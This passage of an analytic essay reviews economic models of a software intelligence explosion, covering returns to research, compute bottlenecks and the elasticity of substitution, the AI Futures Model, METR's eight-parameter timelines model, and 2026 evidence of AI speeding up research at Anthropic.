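A year of progress here includes gains from both software and additional computing power, which are assumed to contribute equally. Since the simulation adds no new chips, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

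With every input at its median, the model has software doubling every three months before the speed-up, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. An eightfold speed-up reduces this to 11 days. The feedback loop then makes progress about a sixth faster, until r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling and progress begins to slow. The first year brings about 26 doublings, or a little over three years of progress. If the initial speed-up had lasted all year, with no feedback and no ceiling, there would have been 32 doublings, or four years of progress.

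In the median case, then, the year's rapid progress comes mostly from the sudden arrival of AI labour and very little from the explosion, so the estimate of three years of progress in one depends less on r than it might seem. But ten years of progress in one generally requires r to stay above 1 for many doublings, and therefore a ceiling on software progress that is far off.

The results depend heavily on the gradual decline of r. If r stayed at 1.2, the same median inputs would produce a singularity after 11 months. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their rule for lowering r is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative. Actual returns might hold up until software gets close to its limits, or drop early when ideas within the current approach run out.

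They also tested two other versions of the model. In one, AI arrives gradually over five years and uses up some of the easy improvements on the way. In the other, developers have to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so each time the pace doubles, they use one doubling of software efficiency to halve the training time instead of making AI better. This changes the probabilities by at most two percentage points, and the broad conclusions hold in both versions. The simulation still assumes that developers can keep shortening training runs for as long as progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues report that these runs can currently take three months or more, which is about eight doublings at the initial pace in the median case.

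### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* questions a step that all these calculations share. They make the growth rate of software proportional to a power of its level, A. Under that assumption, any growth that keeps outpacing an exponential ends in a singularity. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also has to exceed 1.)

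In some other equations, the growth rate rises forever but A stays finite at every date. This happens if the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, perhaps because each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number grows. If A starts at 2.7 and initially grows at a rate of 100% a year, it reaches 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and about 500 million after three. Ord admits that this case is narrow if AI improves continuously, because even slightly diminishing returns would end the acceleration.

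When AI improves in generations, a minimum time per generation rules out a singularity, as Ord's argument about real AI systems showed. Ord also proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite time. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, generation times shrink towards zero but their total has no limit, so there is no singularity even if ability grows astronomically with each generation. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and a singularity occurs at that point even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to ability.

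Doubling times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity, because each generation of AI can be a bigger improvement than the last while taking just as long to build. Eth and Davidson answer the retraining problem by arguing that better software can shorten training. Shorter training can speed up progress for a while, but it could produce a singularity only if training, testing and every other necessary step could keep getting shorter without limit, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

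Ord's analysis also implies that an estimate of r cannot prove a singularity is coming, because a singularity depends on how growth behaves at every future level of A, and data can cover only a finite range. For example, if an AI company's software growth rate rose by ten percentage points every month, its software would never become infinite, even though growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in the first three months would look like the start of hyperbolic growth. Ord counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also look at how those returns are changing and how much shorter a generation can get. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

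## Can AI researchers make up for scarce compute?

Shorter training runs would speed up research only if researchers also had enough chips to test their ideas in experiments, and they might not. With a fixed stock of chips, millions of AI researchers could design better experiments and abandon hopeless ones sooner, but at some point every chip would be in good use and more researchers would add nothing. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, then argues against it.

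AI research spends a lot on equipment. In American science and engineering, equipment takes between 3% and 20% of research budgets, depending on the field. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, analysed 151 computer vision models and estimated that a competitive company doing deep learning research would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as research in those fields. But a large equipment budget doesn't show that the equipment is irreplaceable, which depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between computing power for experiments and researchers' work.

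### A ceiling on research effort

Whitfill and Wu add experiments to the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F^λ

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is cognitive labour, and γ is the weight on compute. θ is a constant. (The paper writes φ for 1 − β.) Once an AI can fully replace a human researcher, labour becomes

L = H + A × C/c

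where H is the number of human researchers, C is the compute for running AI researchers, and c is the compute that one of them needs at the start. Better software therefore keeps adding labour, while K stays where it is. The result depends on σ:

| σ between compute and labour | In the long run, research effort F | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | grows in proportion to A | r above 1 |
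| Exactly 1 | grows in proportion to A^(1−γ) | r above 1/(1−γ) |
| Below 1 | approaches a ceiling | β below 0 |

If σ is above 1, the usual condition on r applies. If σ is 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, r has to exceed 3, which is the same correction that cut Ho and Whitfill's estimates to a third. If σ is below 1, progress could keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

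A ceiling can still be very high. This table gives the speed-up in research from adding labour alone, if compute and labour start out equal in amount and weight and λ is 1:

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

According to Forethought, economists' estimates of σ between labour and capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one estimate for American factories is about 0.7. At 0.7, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than sixfold. Davidson finds any ceiling on this speed-up below tenfold implausible for AI research, and doubts one below thirtyfold, so he puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He guesses the ceiling from conversations with researchers and derives σ from that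 guess, which reverses the usual order of inference.

Davidson adds that, within his range, σ makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter sooner, because in the table a thousandfold increase in labour gives a speed-up of 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other. Even a tenfold speed-up would be a dramatic change, though.

### What four companies bought

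Factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the laboratories' own choices. Compute has become much cheaper over the past decade, while researchers have not. If compute and researchers are close substitutes, a company that wants to keep costs down should respond by using far more compute per researcher. To be exact, when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, the company should use about σ% more of it per researcher:

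ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of computation. Fitting this equation to data on K, H, w and p gives an estimate of σ.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The regression compares each company with itself in different years, so permanent differences between companies don't affect the result.

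Much of the data is guesswork. The best wage figures come from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for its early years, OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They set p to the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. The weakest figure is research compute, which they set at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

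The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 2.58, well above the threshold of 1. Compute per researcher rose much faster than the relative price of compute fell, which is how companies would behave if the two were close substitutes.

### The same purchases, counted as experiments

What researchers need may be experiments of a useful size, and the useful size may grow with the models they are trying to improve. A trick that helps a tiny language model might do nothing for a huge one. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

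E = x × K/T

T is the compute the company uses to train its models, and x is how many times smaller than a frontier run a useful experiment can be. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000.

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. A company hires ten times as many people, and both its research compute and its frontier training runs grow 1,000-fold. Compute per researcher has risen 100-fold after a tenfold fall in its relative price, so σ is 2.

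If we count experiments instead, each one is 1,000 times larger than before, so it costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher, even with cheaper compute. The company runs the same number of experiments with ten times the staff, so experiments per researcher fall only tenfold. Because the relative price rose a hundredfold, σ is 0.5. The same purchases make compute and labour look like complements here, but like substitutes in the first version.

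With the real data, the second version gives σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The gap between the versions survives most changes to the sample (standard errors in brackets, allowing for doubts about the data):

| Data | Observations | σ, counting compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
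|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Another way of pricing compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but the last row fits that description less well. Repricing compute lowers the baseline estimate from 2.58, well above 1, to 0.89, slightly below it. In practice, 0.89 would still allow a large speed-up, with a ceiling of more than 300 times if the weights are equal, but the drop shows how fragile the 2.58 estimate is.

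The second estimate has a worse problem. The data put research compute at one-third of training compute in every case, so K/T never changes and every company is assumed to run the same number of frontier experiments each year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression. Once it cancels, the estimate of σ reflects only how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute has changed.

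The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That makes the ratio nine to one instead of one to three, though the two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not change either estimate of σ, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would distort both.

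Whitfill and Wu argue against the baseline on the grounds that, if it were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ, but doing so changes σ completely. This argument would be more persuasive if they had measured research compute separately. Training compute is also part of what the regression is trying to explain, so ordinary noise could shift the estimate even if the baseline were right. We can't tell from the data which version is right, because they include no independent record of the number or size of experiments.

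### Tasks that only people can do

Whitfill and Wu's calculation begins when AI has replaced human researchers completely. Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies the period before that, when some research tasks still need a person. Here σ is the elasticity between research tasks, and Tadepalli assumes it is below 1. Better software helps in two ways:

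human-only share of tasks: 1 − f = A^(−μ)

AI work per chip, on tasks that AI can do: proportional to A^η

A 1% improvement in software (A) shrinks the human-only share of tasks (1−f) by μ% and raises the work each chip does by η%. Research effort can't exceed the total supply of labour, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. It also can't exceed what people would achieve with unlimited AI help. That limit rises as people concentrate on the remaining tasks, in proportion to 1/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ)), or A^(μ/(1−σ)).

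The lower limit wins. In the long run research effort grows in proportion to A^m, where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ), and

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λm − β)

An explosion therefore requires both λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β. Take λ = 1, β = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, so that m has to exceed 0.8:

| η | μ | μ/(1−σ) | m | Each doubling of A eventually takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 13% less time than the last |
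| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 23% more time |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 7% more time |

With η = 1 and μ = 0.5, progress accelerates to a singularity. Lowering μ to 0.2 prevents this, because people still do a quarter of the tasks after software has improved a thousandfold, which limits how much AI labour can speed up progress. Keeping μ at 0.5 and lowering η to 0.7 also prevents it. AI can then do nearly every task, but a fixed stock of chips can't run enough copies to use that ability.

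In this model, a singularity is possible with σ below 1, even though f reaches 1 only in the limit as the level of technology, A, approaches infinity. Better software speeds up automation here, whereas in Aghion and colleagues' model automation proceeds at a fixed pace, and the remaining human tasks hold growth to that pace. How fast automation spreads can matter as much as whether it is complete, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make the same point about a whole economy.

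Tadepalli estimates both returns by dividing recent growth rates by the continuous growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year. An explosion requires each return to exceed 1. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.2. It relies on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which had been doubling every 131 days. It also assumes that tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer, which implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The 60% figure comes from a fit to only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, so it is an unreliable guide to research projects that last months.

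The central estimate of the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments. Counting it as a research input would raise input growth to about 1.15 a year and lower the efficiency return to 0.8. Even if both conditions held, the ceiling described by Whitfill and Wu could still limit research.

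The figure of 0.92 also averages four very different measurements. The highest, 1.17, comes from the falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. The lowest, 0.09, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. Using the lowest figure alone would give a return of about 0.1, which is too pessimistic because researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still find improvements that work at their current scale. But the gap between the two figures raises the question of how much of what matters in AI research happens only in large models, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ.

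### Small experiments and large models

The low figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which improvements that do not depend on scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for yearly gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which compound over ten years to about 60-fold and almost 10,000-fold. A laboratory that judged its ideas only by their effect on small models would have missed most of their value at the frontier.

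An innovation's effect can be predictable even if it grows with scale. If the innovation saves 5% in a tiny model, 10% in one ten times larger and 15% in one ten times larger again, researchers can extrapolate the trend without training a very large model. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and that more research might improve the method. Extrapolation is much harder when an idea shows no benefit below a certain size. Davidson, who argues that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion early on, accepts that some algorithms may work only on more hardware than anyone has had before.

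One of Davidson's replies to the objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline, this means replacing K with A × K. Both inputs then grow with A, so research effort does too, whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1.

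The reply also lowers the baseline estimate of σ. Suppose software in the invented example had become ten times as efficient. With that improvement counted, compute would have become 100 times cheaper and its use per researcher would have risen 1,000-fold, so σ would be 1.5 instead of 2.

This reply fails if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms also make those runs more powerful, so the ratio of research compute to training compute stays the same and A cancels out. A company could avoid this by holding the ability of its best model fixed for a while and using every improvement to run that model with less compute. It would get a vast number of AI researchers first and a more capable model later. Whether that works depends on how much more those researchers can achieve through numbers alone, without getting any smarter.

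History provides some evidence against the frontier version. Forethought notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Software progress didn't slow down as a result. More researchers joined the field, but with σ close to zero they could not have made up for the missing experiments. Either useful experiments don't have to be close to the frontier, or x rose as researchers learned to get more from small ones. If people could raise x, AI researchers presumably could too, though Whitfill and Wu treat it as fixed. However, compute for experiments of every smaller size grew rapidly over the same decade, so this evidence doesn't show what happens when that growth stops.

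AI researchers might also choose better experiments. Economists' estimates of σ describe the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that AI progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Some work, such as building better tools around an existing model, may need few large experiments, and a company short of compute would shift towards it. After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

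Davidson's most extreme example is less convincing. He notes that, in principle, infinitely many AI researchers could replace an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But those researchers also run on chips, and they would use far more computing power than the experiment.

### Varying labour and compute on purpose

In their 2026 review, Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but they consider it unclear whether experiments do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists experiments among several possible bottlenecks and doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their 2025 findings as inconclusive.

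The regression relied on what the companies happened to buy, and almost all of it was growing at once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories instead give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they propose two cheaper alternatives. Laboratories could run the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

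The survey would probably reveal little about σ, because no manager can reliably tell a 41% increase in research effort from a 47% increase. If compute and labour start out equal in amount and weight, those are the increases from doubling the labour at σ = 1 and σ = 2.58, compared with 25% at σ = 0.3. With 100 times the labour, effort rises by only 35% at σ = 0.3, but tenfold at σ = 1 and 35-fold at σ = 2.58. A laboratory can't hire 100 times as many people for one team, but it can give the team that many more AI agents.

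To distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the experiment must also vary the size of the model that each team has to improve. If teams need more experiment compute to achieve the same percentage gain in a larger model, the frontier version is closer to the truth; otherwise, the baseline is. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose similar tests of how well algorithms carry over from small training runs to large ones. They point out that a test at frontier scale needs as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

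Those organisations are already changing their mix of labour and compute for their own reasons. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If OpenAI had varied that share randomly across teams and recorded the results, it would have much better evidence on σ than 27 observations can provide.

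## The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler version

Nobody knows how much scarce compute will hold back AI researchers, but forecasting a date requires an estimate, and two recent models include one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses 33 parameters to simulate the path from automated coding to superintelligence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note, uses eight. Both model software research at a leading AI company whose chips and staff grow at rates set in advance. Unlike in GATE, economic growth doesn't increase research spending in either model.

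### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model uses three main milestones. An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff, though people still decide what to work on. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher's judgement, so the company no longer needs human researchers. A superintelligence beats the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and its lead over them is twice their lead over the median professional. Takeoff speed here means the time from automated coder to superintelligence.

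The coding tasks are weak links, with σ of about 0.33 according to METR. But AI can eventually do all of them, because the curve for the automated share of coding would rise towards 105% and the model caps it at 100%. Between labour and compute for experiments, σ is about 0.87. If the two start out equal in amount and weight, compute would limit the research speedup from unlimited labour to about a hundredfold.

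Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. When chips limit the number of experiments, researchers with better taste can partly compensate by getting more out of each one. In the original settings, the best researcher at a company got 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median one. The scale continues beyond the human range, so an AI twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median would get 3.7³, or about 50 times the median researcher's value. No one knows whether experiments that good exist.

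Once AI does all the research, better taste speeds up progress and progress improves taste. Ideas also get harder to find, so the result depends on which effect is stronger, as it does with r, the returns to research. If the feedback from taste is stronger, progress becomes explosive, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. This doesn't happen with the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, because each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The crucial input, how fast AI's taste improves, is based on how quickly AI has crossed the human range on other measures, which is weak evidence for a skill that few people have tried to test.

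With Lifland's inputs, takeoff lasts less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. Lifland's personal probabilities are 30% and 60%. The three-year probability is so much higher than the simulated one mainly because AI might also speed up chip production and the wider economy, effects the model leaves out.

The model's predecessor was part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, guessed how long people would need, without AI's help or more training compute, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher (probably about 4 years), then to a vastly superhuman researcher (19 years) and finally to superintelligence (95 years). They also guessed that AI would speed up software progress by factors of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 at the four milestones. Starting from a superhuman coder in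 March 2027, the simulation reached superintelligence about a year later. The newer model usually gives a slower takeoff, mostly because its estimate of how fast taste improves is lower.

### One parameter, two decades

The original AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. The forecasters choose the horizon an automated coder would need and extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches that level.

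The automated coder's arrival date depends heavily on whether successive doublings in the length of tasks AI can do get easier. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks and an automated coder must handle tasks of three working years, or about 6,000 hours. That takes about 12.5 doublings. If each takes five months, AI reaches that level in a little over five years. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, it takes about three years, and if each takes 10% more, nearly ten. The difference is larger in the full model because growth in chips and staff slows in later years, so the remaining doublings take longer. METR points out that changing this one parameter can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

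One reasonable argument is that doublings of AI's time horizon get easier. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon becomes infinite, which can't happen under steady exponential growth. But neither this argument nor the data does much to establish when the trend becomes faster than exponential. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote both forecasts, found that assuming a purely exponential trend moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034, with other inputs unchanged. Using a faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

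Individual horizon measurements are also noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement, company revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. In a simplified version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

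Uplift is a better guide than time horizon because its end point is clearer, but it is hard to measure. A METR study found coding uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which is mildly reassuring, though the same people chose the inputs for all of them.

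The August version also simulates the training run needed to turn better software into a better AI. This made takeoff somewhat slower, as Ord's argument about AI generations would suggest.

### Two equations and eight parameters

Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and didn't depend on time horizons. The first equation is an idea production function for software efficiency, S:

dS/dt = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

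L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, f is the automated share of research tasks, and β is the exponent of diminishing returns. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute. The second equation gives the automated share:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it, so some work is always left for people.

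METR gives these inputs, which Kwa describes as educated guesses:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Automated share f in January 2026 | 0.25–0.5 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of research effort, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Combined exponent, α+ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3–1 |
| Human researchers, L | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
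| Compute, C | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; yearly growth then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The term L/(1−f) means that automation makes labour 1/(1−f) times as productive. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks too quickly to delay the work, and that no amount of AI work can replace the human tasks. The second assumption corresponds to σ = 0, the most pessimistic value possible for substitution between tasks. The Full Takeoff Model gives the same speed-up factor when AI only matches people on each task.

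| Automated share (f) | Labour speed-up, 1/(1−f) | Labour speed-up with unlimited AI, σ = 0.33 | Research speed-up in Kwa's model, mid-range α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.6 |

The last column shows how little of the labour speed-up reaches research. At the middle of each range, α is about 0.21, so making labour 100 times as productive on the same chips speeds up research only 2.6 times. Kwa calls the model's assumptions deliberately conservative, and this low α is probably the most conservative input. Treating labour and compute as Cobb-Douglas instead favours faster progress, since it puts no ceiling on what labour can add.

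### Fast without a singularity

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. (METR gives late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 further down.) By 2035, most simulations have software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as in early 2026, and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high. The upper figure for software is 100 million in the note's later list of findings.

None of these simulations can produce a singularity. When f is close to 1, the labour speed-up is roughly (C × S / E)^v. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(αv−β), so a singularity requires αv to be greater than β. But in Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3.

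This is Tadepalli's condition from the previous section with σ = 0. The main obstacle to a singularity is the small weight on labour, which reflects the importance of compute, rather than the small share of work left unautomated. If β were 0.2, the model could explode with some of these inputs even though f never reached 1. Allowing full automation wouldn't change the typical result. AI labour would then grow in proportion to S, so α would have to exceed β for an explosion, but their mid-range values are 0.21 and 0.65.

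In most of the simulations growth gradually slows, but software can still improve enormously because its efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year, far faster than ordinary growth. If that rate held constant, software would be about two million times as efficient after nine years.

Research output grows mainly because compute does. From January 2026 to 2035, compute grows about a thousandfold, which by itself multiplies research output by about 120 at mid-range exponents. A 14-fold increase in people and 99% automation together raise output only about another fourfold.

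The median date is close to what a simple extrapolation gives. With mid-range inputs, going from the initial automated share to 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year, and at that pace it would reach the required level in late 2031. Automation speeds up this growth, while ideas becoming harder to find and slower growth in chips hold it back, and over these few years the effects largely cancel.

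Diminishing returns (β) and the slowness of automation (1/v) affect the date most. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median only to 2034, and Kwa finds that getting past 2036 takes high values of both. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed. That seems too strong, because the model assumes that chips and staff keep growing and that enough effective compute will automate almost any research task. Both assumptions could fail without progress hitting a wall. There is also no useful way to check the model against the past, since AI did very little of the research before 2025.

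### What happened in 2026

METR soon published evidence relevant to both models in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up and ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation.

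The central figure comes from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

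In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret the report to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the AI Futures Model had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. In August the team had judged AI progress to be 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, but by this new measure it was five months ahead of the scenario.

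The forecasts changed a lot. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. In November, all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

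Lifland and colleagues updated the model's forecast by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman researcher is February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because progress then looks less steep. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering works well if the equations are right and only the inputs were wrong. But a model that misses this badly may have the wrong equations, in which case filtering just keeps the unusual runs that happen to fit. The team looked for the cause of the miss and reached no strong conclusion. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research give this some support, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts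 on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But Anthropic staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous AI work.

The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees that forecasts should have moved, but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It also asks why forecasters reacted so strongly to one report when the companies had been describing the same speed-up for months. This is a good question, because a forecast that moves by years after a single report was probably too confident before it and may be too confident now.

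### Inputs that look too slow or too fast

The forecasters initially overestimated how long time horizons take to double. Their median estimate was 5.5 months, which they cut to between 4 and 4.5 in April. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to scale up reinforcement learning. METR's November 2026 report again found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

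If METR's estimate is roughly right, both models also underestimated how much partial automation would speed up research. In Kwa's model, a 1.7-fold speed-up at mid-range α requires labour to be about 12 times as productive, which means automating 92% of research tasks. Even at the highest α in the range, 78% of tasks must be automated. If automation continued at the model's starting pace, it would reach about 56% by November 2026. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported working up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. A more likely explanation for the speed-up is that labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or that AI was already improving the choice of experiments, which the eight-parameter model leaves out.

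Kwa's starting rate for software may be too fast. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models was closer to a threefold gain each year. Using that figure in the simple extrapolation above moves 99% automation from late 2031 to early 2033. But the two rates may not measure quite the same thing, and the speed-up at Anthropic suggests recent progress has been faster than the older trend.

Time horizons may also overstate what AI can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal OpenAI data to argue that the length of real tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. Anthropic's index has the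 same weakness because it also consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers. If research taste improves more slowly than scores on such tasks, automated coding could arrive on the new schedule while the superhuman researcher takes years longer.

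## Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek: a singularity within six years

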